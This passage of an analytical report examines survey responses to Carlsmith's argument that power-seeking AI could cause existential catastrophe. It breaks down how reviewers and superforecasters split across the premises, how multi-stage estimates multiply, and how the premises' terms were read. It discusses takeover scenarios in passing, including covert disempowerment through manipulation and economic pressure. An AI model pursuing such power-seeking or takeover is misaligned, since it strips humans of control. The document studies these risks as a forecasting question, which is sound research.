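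Non-expert 6's answers imply about an 81% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, but an 80% chance that people keep control afterwards (own arithmetic). Carlsmith and Non-expert 6 disagree a great deal about how much harm is coming, but much less about the overall risk of catastrophe, which Non-expert 6 put at 12%.

Good Judgment's original table gave 0.01% for four of Non-expert 8's answers. Carlsmith replaced these after reading the review, because its text supported looser answers such as "well below 0.5%". The change barely affects the group's results. Restoring 0.01% for all four answers would move the Disempowerment median from 13.5% to 12% and the Catastrophe median from 76.5% to 75% (own arithmetic).

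### AI experts and generalists

If knowing more about AI made superforecasters more worried, the ten experts should have given higher totals than the eleven generalists. They did not, at least at the median (own arithmetic throughout the table, leaving out answers that are not a single number):

| Median, working alone | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
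| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 75% | 89.5% | 65% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 20% | 0.15% |
| Non-experts | 60% | 82% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 96.5% | 0.35% |

The experts were more confident than the generalists that APS systems would arrive and that making them safe would be hard, but their probability for High-Impact Failures was a third of the generalists'. The two groups barely differed on Disempowerment.

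The experts also disagreed with each other more. Their totals include the four lowest and the highest clear one, while the generalists' clear totals range only from 0.1% to 12%. With so few people in each group, one person's answer can shift a median considerably. The experts' median of 13.5% for High-Impact Failures is the midpoint between one person's 7% and another's 20%. The data don't support the idea that superforecasters doubted the argument because they knew too little about AI, but there are too few forecasters to show that expertise lowers the estimate.

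The largest difference is on Catastrophe, where the experts' median was 20% and the generalists' was 96.5%. This premise is about how bad it would be for humanity to lose control forever. It's hard to see why knowledge of AI would change the answer so much, so the difference may have another cause.

### Doubts about disempowerment and catastrophe

Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters, including all the generalists, agreed to publish their reviews. The written arguments had not changed Carlsmith's views much when he posted the results, though he suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, which people find harder to put into words than the considerations themselves. The pattern of answers also shows where each person's doubts were concentrated and where the survey's wording may have mattered.

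Eighteen of the 21 gave Disempowerment a lower probability than Carlsmith's 40%, and nine gave it 5% or less. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a separate project in which a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ranked the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking among their most important cruxes. One would expect these cruxes from people who doubt that an AI system could, or would, go from doing damage to taking control.

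Some of the variation may come from the word "disempowerment". Garfinkel had already complained about it in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He thought it clearly covered a world where AI systems kill people, or where an AI government imprisons or persecutes them. He was less sure about other cases, such as the world dominated by software copies of human minds in the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Carlsmith replied that he would also count futures where humans are not persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their aims, especially on a cosmic scale.

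A forecaster who pictures only killing and imprisonment is answering a narrower question than Carlsmith asked, and will tend to give a lower probability. The same forecaster will tend to give the next premise a higher probability, because disempowerment through mass death is almost certainly an existential catastrophe. Someone who also counts a comfortable future in which people have little say might find disempowerment more likely but less terrible. The 5% and 40% medians could therefore mix answers from people who read disempowerment narrowly with answers from people who read it broadly.

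The answers on Catastrophe were more divided than the medians suggest. Nine superforecasters gave it 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less. None of the original 21 answered between 20% and 50%, but the team later arrived at a median of 40%.

A low answer can be consistent, since this premise depends partly on values. But Expert 1's answer of 0.1% requires near certainty that humanity's permanent loss of control would not ruin its future. It seems more likely that some people estimated the chance that disempowerment and catastrophe both happen, instead of the chance of catastrophe given disempowerment. Expert 4 gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three answers, and 5% for the overall estimate. Those numbers make little sense as conditional probabilities to multiply together, but they are roughly what someone would write if they thought a trillion-dollar failure, a takeover and a catastrophe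 were about equally likely.

Expert 1's low answers on the last two premises strongly affect the bottom of the range. If Expert 1 had given Catastrophe Carlsmith's 95%, the product would be about 0.01%, which is nearly a thousand times the actual figure but still very small (own arithmetic). A misread question can't explain all the low totals, since Non-experts 5, 7 and 11 gave Catastrophe 99% or 100% and still had totals of 0.5% or lower.

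### From working alone to working as a team

On all six premises, the team's median in May 2023 was further from Carlsmith's answer than the median of the people working alone had been. The first three medians started slightly above his answers and rose, and the last three started below his and fell. The biggest change in percentage points was on Catastrophe, where the median dropped from 76.5% to 40%. The median for Disempowerment fell by more than half.

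The superforecasters' median overall probability rose from 0.3% alone to 1% as a team, closer to Carlsmith's 5%. But the product of their medians for the six premises fell from about 0.9% to 0.2% (own arithmetic). Whether teamwork made them more or less worried therefore depends on the measure.

Two other things changed along with the move to teamwork, so the change in answers shouldn't be credited to teamwork alone. One was the state of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds, and forecasters who tried it may have raised their answers on Timelines without hearing a teammate's arguments.

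The people taking part also changed. The final medians include superforecasters who were not among the original 21, and a few new people can move a median a long way when the existing answers fall into two clusters. If six newcomers had all given Catastrophe 30%, the median would have dropped from 76.5% to 40%, even if none of the original forecasters had changed their mind. Five newcomers with answers below 5% would have lowered the median for Disempowerment from 13.5% to 5% (own arithmetic). There is no evidence that the newcomers answered this way, but the final medians are consistent with it.

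Separating these explanations would require each original forecaster's answers from both rounds, and ideally a comparison group that kept working alone over the same eight months. Carlsmith's table gives only a single row of medians for the final round, so it also doesn't show whether the two clusters of overall estimates had moved closer together. A median of 1% could mean that most people had settled near 1%, or that the team still had a large group well below it and a smaller group well above.

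The first round shows what 21 people concluded without hearing from each other, although they had all seen the same report, which included Carlsmith's numbers. The second round gives the group's answer after its members had a chance to catch misreadings and raise points that others had missed. It is the better figure to quote for what Good Judgment's superforecasters believed in 2023, but it doesn't show how much they learned from talking to each other.

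## Which premises divided people most?

Both groups split over Disempowerment. The invited reviewers also split over Alignment Difficulty and Timelines, and the superforecasters over High-Impact Failures. Disagreement about Incentives made almost no difference to either group's totals. These rankings are based on a few dozen people, and several of the rankings change if you leave out one person.

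### Dividing a gap between two people

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to about 0.4%, so Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's (own arithmetic, as is every figure below that has no named source). That ratio is exactly the product of the ratios between their answers on each premise:

2.57 × 1.13 × 5 × 1.8 × 3.17 × 1.31 ≈ 108

The six ratios multiply to 108, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 108. This gives each premise a definite share of the gap. For example, Alignment Difficulty's share is log 5 divided by log 108, or about 34%, whatever the base of the logarithm.

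| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Share of the gap | Carlsmith ÷ Thorstad | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 2.6 | 20% | 0.87 | −1% |
| Incentives | 1.1 | 3% | 4 | 11% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 5 | 34% | 400 | 48% |
| High-Impact Failures | 1.8 | 13% | 2.2 | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 3.2 | 25% | 80 | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 1.3 | 6% | 0.97 | 0% |
| All six | 108 | 100% | 233,000 | 100% |

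Kokotajlo gave every premise a higher probability than Garfinkel did, and no single premise accounts for most of the gap. If they had agreed on Alignment Difficulty, their biggest disagreement, the product of Kokotajlo's probabilities would still be more than 21 times Garfinkel's.

The gap between Carlsmith and Thorstad is over 2,000 times as large, and 84% of it comes from Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. If they had agreed on those two premises, their final estimates would have differed by a factor of about 7. Timelines has a negative share because Thorstad's answer was higher than Carlsmith's, which narrows the gap slightly.

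A gap measured in percentage points can't be divided this neatly, because the size of the same disagreement depends on the other five answers. If Kokotajlo adopted Garfinkel's answer on Alignment Difficulty, his product would fall by about 35 points, from 44% to 9%. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's, his product would rise by less than 2 points, from 0.4% to 2%.

### The invited reviewers

For more than two people, the variance of the logarithms replaces the gap, measuring how widely a group's answers scatter around their average. With natural logarithms, a variance of 0.5 means that answers typically lie about a factor of 2 from the centre of the group, and a variance of 0.05 means a factor of about 1.25.

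Nine reviewers besides Thorstad gave answers that can be used in this calculation, if Wallace's missing answer on Catastrophe is treated as 100%. Soares and Anonymous 2 gave too few separate figures to be included.

| Premise | Lowest and highest of the nine | Variance, nine reviewers | Variance without Wallace and Anonymous 1 | Variance with Thorstad added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 10%, 90% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
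| Incentives | 50%, 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 15%, 80% | 0.31 | 0.34 | 4.13 |
| High-Impact Failures | 10%, 95% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Disempowerment | 20%, 95% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
| Catastrophe | 50%, 98% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The nine reviewers' answers varied most on Timelines and High-Impact Failures, measured either by variance or by the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest. Each premise ranks this high largely because of one reviewer. Wallace gave Timelines 10%, while everyone else gave it at least 25%, and without him its variance falls from 0.51 to 0.21. Anonymous 1 gave High-Impact Failures 10%, while everyone else gave it at least 40%. Without that reviewer its variance falls from 0.50 to 0.10, so the other eight agreed fairly well on this premise.

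With both people removed, Alignment Difficulty ranks first and Disempowerment second. Adding Thorstad to the nine gives the same order but much larger variances, since his 0.1% alone raises the variance for Alignment Difficulty from 0.31 to 4.13. But if he had written 1% instead, that variance would be 1.8 and Disempowerment would rank first.

Logarithms give the most weight to the smallest answers, which is awkward because those are the hardest for people to tell apart. Open Philanthropy had asked only for rough probabilities, and someone who thinks a claim is very unlikely may have no strong reason to write 0.1% rather than 1%.

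*A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, an earlier work, presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. The modellers fitted a curve to the same reviewers' answers on each premise. The curve for Timelines was almost uniform, meaning that the answers were spread nearly evenly from 0% to 100%. On Catastrophe, the reviewers agreed that the probability was close to 100%.

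The article also says that two experts on AI risk might well give 15% and 80% for the same claim, which would be unusual for two meteorologists forecasting rain. Those figures happen to be the lowest and highest of the nine answers on Alignment Difficulty.

How much people disagreed about Catastrophe depends on whether the spread is measured in probabilities or odds. Aschenbrenner's 50% is about half of the 98% that Kokotajlo and Nanda gave, but he gave the premise a 50% chance of being false, which is 25 times their 2%. Measured in odds, Catastrophe moves from near the bottom of the ranking to second place, behind High-Impact Failures, and Incentives comes last. Odds are better for comparing how differently people see a premise, while probabilities are better for judging how much their disagreement changes the product of the premises' probabilities.

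### Which agreement would have helped most

People can disagree widely on a premise without adding much to the spread of their totals. For example, Anonymous 1 gave a very low answer on High-Impact Failures but high answers on Timelines, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, so the low answer brought their total back towards the middle of the group. The table below measures each premise's contribution by how much the spread of totals would shrink if everyone in the group gave the same answer to that premise and kept their other answers. A minus sign means that the spread would grow.

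| Premise everyone agrees on | Fall in the variance of totals, nine reviewers | Fall in the variance of totals, 19 superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 34% | −3% |
| Incentives | 0% | −4% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 41% | 2% |
| High-Impact Failures | 10% | 45% |
| Disempowerment | 35% | 47% |
| Catastrophe | 17% | 26% |

Agreement on High-Impact Failures would have reduced the spread among reviewers only a little, even though its variance is the second highest. Agreement on any one of Alignment Difficulty, Disempowerment or Timelines would have removed at least a third of the spread. Those three are too close to rank with confidence. Leaving out Wallace, for example, puts Disempowerment just ahead of Alignment Difficulty, at 40% and 39%. Adding Thorstad makes the same two premises stand out much more, at 71% for Alignment Difficulty and 59% for Disempowerment.

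The percentages in each column don't add up to 100% because people's answers on different premises are related. Removing disagreement about one premise also removes the way it tends to reinforce or cancel disagreement about the others.

The ranking also depends on where Carlsmith drew the line between High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, because Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 had similar expectations but divided them differently between the two premises. Merging the two into one gives a variance of 0.70 among the nine reviewers, higher than for any of the original six premises.

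A comment published with *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes a workshop whose participants had trouble with the same premise. They discussed several ways AI systems might take over, including covertly through manipulation and economic pressure, and found a trillion dollars of damage an unnatural intermediate step in some of these scenarios. They also weren't sure whether money spent on defence should count as damage.

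The workshop also identified a problem with conditioning on the first three premises. Alignment Difficulty can be true even if some developers build aligned systems, so anyone estimating High-Impact Failures has to average over very different worlds. In one, aligned systems are already helping with defence; in another, early accidents have led to a strong response; in a third, a dangerous system appears too quickly for anyone to respond. Two people could agree about what would happen in each world and still give different estimates, because they disagree about how likely each world is.

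The article suggests a shorter version of the argument, with one step each for building the technology, alignment, and takeover by misaligned systems. The variances of the reviewers' answers for these steps are about 0.45, 0.31 and 1.06, respectively. The takeover step combines three of Carlsmith's premises, so it can vary more than the others. Still, these nine reviewers disagreed most about what happens after someone has built a misaligned system.

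### The superforecasters

The same is true of the superforecasters, to a far greater degree. Nineteen of the 21 gave a usable number for every premise when working alone. The exceptions are Non-expert 8 and Expert 2, whose 0.0% for Disempowerment has no logarithm.

| Premise | Lowest and highest of the 19 | Variance, 19 superforecasters | Variance without Experts 1, 8 and 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
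| Timelines | 5%, 91.5% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Incentives | 30%, 100% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 5%, 100% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| High-Impact Failures | 0.001%, 100% | 8.17 | 1.28 |
| Disempowerment | 0.1%, 70% | 3.32 | 2.23 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1%, 100% | 2.82 | 0.92 |

Non-expert 6 gave High-Impact Failures a probability of 100%, which is 100,000 times Expert 8's 0.001%. Much of that premise's lead in variance comes from Expert 8. Without Expert 8, its variance falls to 3.3, level with Disempowerment, and much of the remaining variance comes from Expert 10's 0.054%. The variance for Catastrophe depends heavily on Expert 1, whose 0.1% may come from a misread question. Without Expert 1, it falls from 2.8 to 0.8.

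If all three of these people are left out, the last three premises still vary most, but Disempowerment now varies the most of all and Catastrophe only slightly more than Timelines. Agreement on Disempowerment would then remove about 49% of the spread in totals, compared with about 37% for High-Impact Failures, 24% for Alignment Difficulty and 15% for Catastrophe.

Expert 2's zero could also change the order. If the table rounded a positive number down to zero, and that number was below about 0.0004%, Disempowerment would rank ahead of High-Impact Failures for the group as a whole. There is good reason not to treat the answer as an exact zero, because it would then be infinitely far from every other answer on a logarithmic scale, and no other disagreement would affect the ranking.

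Disempowerment is the strongest candidate for the premise that divided the superforecasters most, because its ranking depends least on any one person's answer. The superforecasters were also very divided on High-Impact Failures. Seven of the 19 gave it 20% or less, so two extreme answers alone don't explain the wide spread. The reviewers were less divided on this premise, and eight of them gave it between 40% and 95%.

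Disagreement over the catastrophe premise is harder to interpret because some forecasters may have misread the question and because the answer depends largely on philosophy and ethics, as Carlsmith points out.

The superforecasters disagreed more about Alignment Difficulty than the nine reviewers did, with variances of 0.69 and 0.31 respectively. But this disagreement explains little of the difference in the superforecasters' totals, because their answers on later premises varied much more. For instance, Expert 8 gave Alignment Difficulty 100% and Non-expert 3 gave it 5%, yet the product of Non-expert 3's answers is still thousands of times as high as Expert 8's.

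### People who lean high or low throughout

Some reviewers gave higher answers than the others on nearly every premise. Kokotajlo's answers are above the median of the nine reviewers on all six premises, and Lifland's are above it on five and equal to it on Timelines. Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's are never above it. When a reviewer's answers consistently differ in one direction, the differences compound as the probabilities for each premise are multiplied together.

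If the nine reviewers' answers on the six premises were unrelated, the variance of their log products would be roughly the sum of the premise variances, about 1.7. The actual variance is about 2.7. The difference comes from the covariances between premises, because reviewers who answered high on one premise tended to answer high on others. A typical reviewer's product therefore differs from the centre of the group by a factor of about 5.2, compared with about 3.7 if the answers were unrelated.

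Timelines and Alignment Difficulty are the most clearly linked premises, with a correlation of about 0.73 between the logarithms of reviewers' estimates. Reviewers who thought APS systems less likely by 2070 also tended to think alignment would be easier. Wallace linked the two because he suspected that knowing how to build such systems would bring an understanding of their goals. The correlation between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment is about 0.61. High-Impact Failures doesn't fit the pattern. Its correlation with Timelines is about −0.36 because Wallace and Anonymous 1 gave opposite extremes on those two premises.

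This is different from the premises making one another more likely. Each answer is already conditional on the earlier premises, so a person can account for those connections perfectly and still give higher conditional probabilities than everyone else. One shared cause may be a general view of how well institutions cope with new technology. Kokotajlo's pessimism about civilisation's response, for instance, bears on both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. Temperament could also explain it, as could how comfortable someone is with numbers near 0% or 100%. It isn't possible to separate these explanations from the answers alone.

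Nine people are also few enough for a pattern like this to appear by chance. If we repeatedly shuffled the answers to each of the six premises separately among the reviewers, the variance of the log products would average about 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.74. The actual variance of 2.7 is about 1.4 standard deviations above that average, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

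Wallace could reasonably be left out of this test because he didn't answer all six questions. The figures for the other eight are 3.0 for the log products and 1.5 for the sum, an excess of about 2.3 standard deviations. Adding Thorstad to the nine widens the difference to 17.2 against 7.8, but mostly because one person gave both of the tiny answers.

The superforecasters show much less of this general lean. The variance of their log products is about 17.9, and the variances of the six premises add up to about 15.8. The excess is only about half a standard deviation, so shuffling their answers would often produce one as large. Without Experts 1, 8 and 10, the figures are 7.6 and 6.1, which is still weak evidence of a general lean. Many of these forecasters combined high answers on some premises with very low answers on others, as Expert 8 did. Scepticism about one premise therefore does little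 to predict a superforecaster's views on the rest.

The interactive model in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* treats people's answers on different premises as independent, though the article says they are probably correlated. This assumption probably understates how much the reviewers disagreed, because a made-up reviewer whose answers each come from a different person will rarely be as consistently worried as Kokotajlo or as consistently hopeful as Garfinkel.

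## Do the premises multiply to what people believe overall?

For most people, the premises do multiply to their stated overall probability, although many may simply have reported the product as their overall view. Ten of the invited reviewers gave enough answers to multiply, and all except Kokotajlo stated a total that matches their product or comes very close. So did 13 of the 18 superforecasters who gave a single clear total when working alone. Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

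| | Lowest of the six answers | Product | Stated total | Stated ÷ product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Non-expert 6 | 20% | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Non-expert 1 | 20% | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Expert 9 | 10% | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Expert 10 | 0.054% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Expert 4 | 5% | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |

Kokotajlo would only have to raise his typical answer by six points to reconcile his two figures. Six answers of 87% multiply to about 43%, and six answers of 93% multiply to about 65%.

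Experts 9 and 4 are a different case, because a product can't exceed its smallest factor. Expert 9 gave Catastrophe 10%, so even complete certainty about the other five premises would give a total of 10%, not the 15% they reported. Expert 4 could get to 5% only by raising every answer except Disempowerment to 100%. Expert 4 seems to have ignored the conditions on the last three premises, and Expert 9 may have done the same on Disempowerment, where their answer equals their total. That wouldn't explain why Expert 9's total is higher than their answer on Catastrophe.

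If that is what happened, the stated totals better reflect what these two people believed. Five superforecasters stated totals of 5% or more, but only Expert 3 and Non-expert 6 have products that high. Using products instead of stated totals for all 18 people lowers the mean from 2.6% to 1.6%.

Expert 10's gap arises partly because Carlsmith averaged this forecaster's two sets of answers, and a product of averages need not equal the average of the products. If someone answers 10% to each of two premises on one reading and 90% to each on the other, the products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%, but the averaged answers, 50% each, multiply to 25%. Given Expert 10's averages, though, the two products could average at most about 0.03%, so the stated 0.1% was probably still higher than the premises implied.

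### Multiplying a group's medians

Between the superforecasters' two rounds, the product of the group's medians fell while the median of the stated totals rose. This could happen even if every member multiplied correctly, so it doesn't show that the group contradicted itself.

The product of the median answers can be much higher or lower than every person's own product. Suppose three people each give two premises 90% and one premise 1%, and each picks a different premise for the 1%. The median on every premise is 90%, so the medians multiply to 73%, but each person's own product is 0.8%. If each person instead gives one premise 90% and the other two 10%, and each picks a different premise for the 90%, the medians multiply to 0.1% and each person's own product is 0.9%.

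The superforecasters' first round resembles the example with the scattered low answers. Of the 20 people who gave a number for every premise, 14 put at least one premise at 10% or less, but their low answers were spread over five of the six premises, and no premise has a median that low. Multiplying these 20 people's medians for each premise gives about 1%, while the median of their individual products is about 0.14%. The product of the first-round medians therefore overstates the typical superforecaster's view about sevenfold.

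In the final round the difference reversed, and stated totals were higher than the product of the medians. The pattern of answers may have changed, or more people may have stated totals above their own products, perhaps after discussing the problem with teammates, but determining which would require the individual final answers.

Geometric means would avoid the mismatch, because the product of the premises' geometric means always equals the geometric mean of the products. But a few tiny answers pull them down a long way. For the 19 superforecasters who gave no zeros, the result is about 0.05%.

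### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought Carlsmith's method would tend to give answers that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between those figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

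Taken literally, this doesn't describe how the reviewers answered. Only 10 of the 59 usable answers from the ten reviewers lie between 40% and 60%, and only 25 of the 120 answers from the 20 superforecasters do. But people can avoid 50% and still make the error Soares cared about more, which is to estimate each step without accounting for what the earlier steps, if true, would imply about the world.

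An example shows how large the error can be. Imagine three premises that all depend on whether institutions are competent, which you think is a coin toss. In a future with competent institutions each premise has a 20% chance of holding, and in a future with incompetent ones each has an 80% chance. Judged alone, every premise gets 50%, and three of those multiply to 12.5%. Now follow 1,000 futures:

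| | Competent institutions | Incompetent institutions | Total | Correct conditional probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | – |
| After premise 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 50% |
| After premise 2 | 20 | 320 | 340 | 68% |
| After premise 3 | 4 | 256 | 260 | 76% |

The right answer is 26%, more than twice the 12.5%. Multiplication produces it if the person answers 50%, 68% and 76%. The later numbers are higher because incompetent institutions are increasingly common among the futures that remain after each stage. Soares made the same point about forecasts in general, arguing that if the first few unlikely stages come true, something is probably driving the whole series. He thought the statistician Nate Silver had missed this when estimating Donald Trump's chance of the Republican nomination in stages.

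Soares also answered the six-premise version himself. He guessed that it would give a lower number than the 77% he had reached with three premises, and his off-the-cuff answers came to 69%. That eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between him and most other reviewers, so the number of premises can't explain much of the gap unless it affects their estimates far more than his.

Carlsmith agreed that correlations matter but did not think a long argument is suspect in itself. He thought some claims do require many things to go a certain way, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. It would be a mistake to give that prediction a high probability just to avoid multiplying the probabilities of its parts. He recommended dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any common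 cause a premise of its own. He suggested three such premises: very fast AI progress, a generally incompetent civilisation, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist at Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is right about most things.

The last of these differs in kind from the other two. Carlsmith saw no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds. But if Yudkowsky proves right about one contested question, an observer should trust him more on the next, even if the two questions are causally unrelated. A forecaster who believes that alignment has nothing to do with institutions may be right and still give conditional probabilities that are too low, because they haven't considered what being wrong about the earlier premises would imply about their own judgment.

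In response to Soares's point that only a narrow range of systems could do enormous damage and still be stopped, Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his 40% answer on the Disempowerment premise. Doubling it to 80% would raise his overall estimate from 5% to 10%.

The superforecasters' low answers on Disempowerment raise the same problem more sharply. By this step, the argument assumes that someone has chosen to deploy dangerous systems and that safeguards have failed to prevent enormous damage. That is evidence of incompetence, which should raise the estimate. But the damage would also frighten people into acting, so someone who expects a strong response can give a low estimate without contradicting themselves. Whether 5% is too low depends on which effect is stronger, and that can't be determined from the structure of the argument.

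### Changing the number of steps, or the direction

Carlsmith had tried to guard against these problems in an appendix to his report, where he added a three-premise version of the argument and rephrased both versions in terms of things going well. The three-premise version also came out at about 5%. This suggests that his estimates are consistent, but he already knew the result of the longer version, and it almost certainly influenced him.

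Soares preferred the shorter version and thought the reversed ones missed his point. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so humanity survives if any of them fails. Restating the argument in terms of survival turns a 5% chance of catastrophe into a 95% chance of avoiding it, and someone who answers 50% at each of six steps gives survival a 63 in 64 chance. Carlsmith replied that he meant the reversed versions to counter the feeling that a careful person should assign low probabilities to claims, whatever the claims are.

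Soares wanted an argument in which *survival* requires several things at once. In his illustration, which used numbers that were not his own, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Moderate uncertainty about each condition therefore makes catastrophe look likely, the opposite of its effect in Carlsmith's version.

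Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether survival really needs all three conditions. People might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years, or despite a mediocre research culture. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and survives 30% of the time when at least one is missing, its chance of survival is about 46%, not 22.5%. The list gives a pessimistic answer mainly because it treats every condition as necessary. Carlsmith's own list will similarly give an optimistic answer if catastrophe doesn't need all of his premises.

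He thought it nearly did. Almost any story of AI takeover includes a great deal of damage, disempowerment and a lost future, so he saw few ways around the last three premises. He worried that the premises missed routes without strong incentives, and routes where alignment is easy but people fail anyway, though he didn't think these made up anywhere near half of the risk. Lifland's figures fit that judgment, with a 30% chance of catastrophe through the six premises and a 35–40% chance of any AI-caused existential catastrophe.

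Lifland complains that Carlsmith's framing draws attention to particular systems and away from the number of developers, and this complaint applies even within a single premise. High-Impact Failures, for example, requires only that *some* deployed systems fail badly. If ten developers each have an independent 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, the probability that all ten avoid it is only 11%. The correct probability for the premise would then be 89%, which many people might hesitate to write because it looks overconfident.

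Real developers learn from each other's failures, and governments can shut the rest down after the first disaster, so developers' chances of causing one aren't independent. The calculation would also overstate the danger if most developers used the same safe design. Still, Lifland identified an error that makes the answer too low, and better conditioning won't fix it because it occurs within a single step.

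Good Judgment tried to catch this problem by adding a survey question in which forecasters compared the product with a direct estimate. But they had already seen the product, which made it hard to give an independent estimate. Good Judgment also warned them, in wording that *Superforecasting the premises* reproduces, that multiplying many premises might bias people towards low numbers. The 13 matching totals are therefore weak evidence that those forecasters' direct estimates agreed with their products, and the four higher totals are weak evidence of a bias.

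Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put his own numbers on the argument without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He later raised this to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated High-Impact Failures. So someone can reach an estimate near 5% without copying it. But Shah used the same premises, so any bias from the premises themselves would have affected him too.

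A better test would randomly assign each person to the three-premise argument, the six-premise argument or a single direct question. None of these surveys did this.

### Differences in how people read the premises

Some of the gaps between people's answers may come from misreadings or typos rather than disagreement about AI. Anonymous 2's review has two ambiguities that would move the total in opposite directions. If this reviewer misread Catastrophe and would have accepted Carlsmith's 95%, their other answers would imply only that the total is below about 0.5%, instead of the stated 0.001%. If ">99%" on Timelines was meant to be 0.99%, the total should be about a hundred times lower. The review is too uncertain to use as the low end of a range.

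Non-expert 10's total of "20% or around 0%" is just as hard to use. Their answers multiply to about 0.0002%, which fits "around 0%", while the 20% matches their answer on Catastrophe. This forecaster may have been unsure whether to give the chance of the whole scenario or only of its last step.

Other people may have understood the structure but interpreted the terms differently. Strategic awareness could mean having a rough model of how people and institutions work, or a model good enough to plan a takeover. On the looser reading, APS systems arrive sooner but pose less of a threat, so Timelines should get a higher probability and Disempowerment a lower one. Someone using the looser reading might answer 80% and 5% on those two premises, and someone using the stricter reading 40% and 10%. Both pairs multiply to 4%, so the two people would appear to disagree on each premise even if their overall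 estimates were the same.

The catastrophe premise raises a different difficulty because the answer depends partly on values. In *Superforecasting the premises*, Carlsmith says this makes him less willing to defer to the superforecasters on it. A good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't obviously qualify someone to judge whether a future run by AI systems could be good.

The Catastrophe premise greatly lowers the product for some individuals but not for the typical superforecaster. If all 20 people with complete answers had given it 95%, Expert 7's product would rise from 0.8% to 3.8% and Expert 9's from 0.4% to 3.9%, but the median would rise only from 0.14% to 0.17%. Most of the low products were already low because of earlier premises, so neither ethics nor misreading of the last question can explain the group's low median.

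### The questions about AGI

Open Philanthropy also commissioned AGI forecasts from the superforecasters, which give another check on the premises because the forecasters didn't go through six steps. The final team medians were 12% for AGI existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. But the same project's median for APS systems by 2070 was 80%.

Carlsmith points out that the two answers are technically compatible, though he leaves open whether the definitions justify so large a gap. One difference is that an APS system can fall well short of general human ability. Another is that Timelines is about whether building such systems will be *possible and affordable*, while the AGI question is about whether AGI will *exist*. The second difference probably explains little of the gap, because the team gave Incentives 90%, so it expected few futures in which people could build APS systems but had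 no strong reason to.

If the forecasters were consistent, the definitions must therefore account for most of the gap. Assuming that nearly all AGI would count as an APS system, the medians imply that in half of the futures where people can build APS systems by 2070, AGI doesn't exist by then. Many superforecasters may have pictured APS systems that are very good at a few things and very bad at others, which would help explain why they put such a low probability on Disempowerment.

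Their two estimates of catastrophe are closer than they seem. The team gave 1% for the six-premise scenario by 2070, and 6% for a catastrophe from loss of control over AGI by 2200, *assuming* that AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying the 6% by the 40% chance of AGI removes the assumption and gives 2.4%, a little over twice the stated 1%. The 2.4% is also about 12 times the 0.2% from multiplying the premises, so a supporter of Soares might take it as evidence that people give higher estimates when a question is split into fewer parts.

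The later deadline is a strong competing explanation. By these medians, 28 of the 40 percentage points for AGI by 2070 fall after 2043, so most futures with AGI by 2070 leave fewer than 27 years for a catastrophe before the six premises' deadline. The AGI question allows another 130 years. It also covers any loss of control that ruins humanity's future, whether or not a system seeks power or does a trillion dollars of damage first. Because the deadline and the scenario both differ, the gap between 0.2% and 2.4% can't measure how much the six steps lowered the team's answer.

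## Did splitting the question into premises narrow the disagreement?

Nobody knows whether the premises brought people's overall probability estimates closer together, because the surveys on Carlsmith's argument had no comparison group that made estimates without them. The premises did make it easier to see where people disagreed. The outcome being forecast may not be known until 2070, so evidence on whether the premises improved accuracy has to come from experiments on other topics.

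Splitting a question into premises can narrow a disagreement, show where it lies, or make the estimates more accurate, and it can do one of these without the others. Two people who start at 1% and 10% might discover that they differ only on Disempowerment and still end at 1% and 10%. A group can also narrow its disagreement by converging on the wrong number.

### What the surveys show about spread

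Good Judgment's superforecasters all worked through the six premises and made their direct estimates only after seeing the product of their answers. The invited reviewers could see Carlsmith's probabilities, so if their totals had been close, the reason could have been his numbers rather than his premises.

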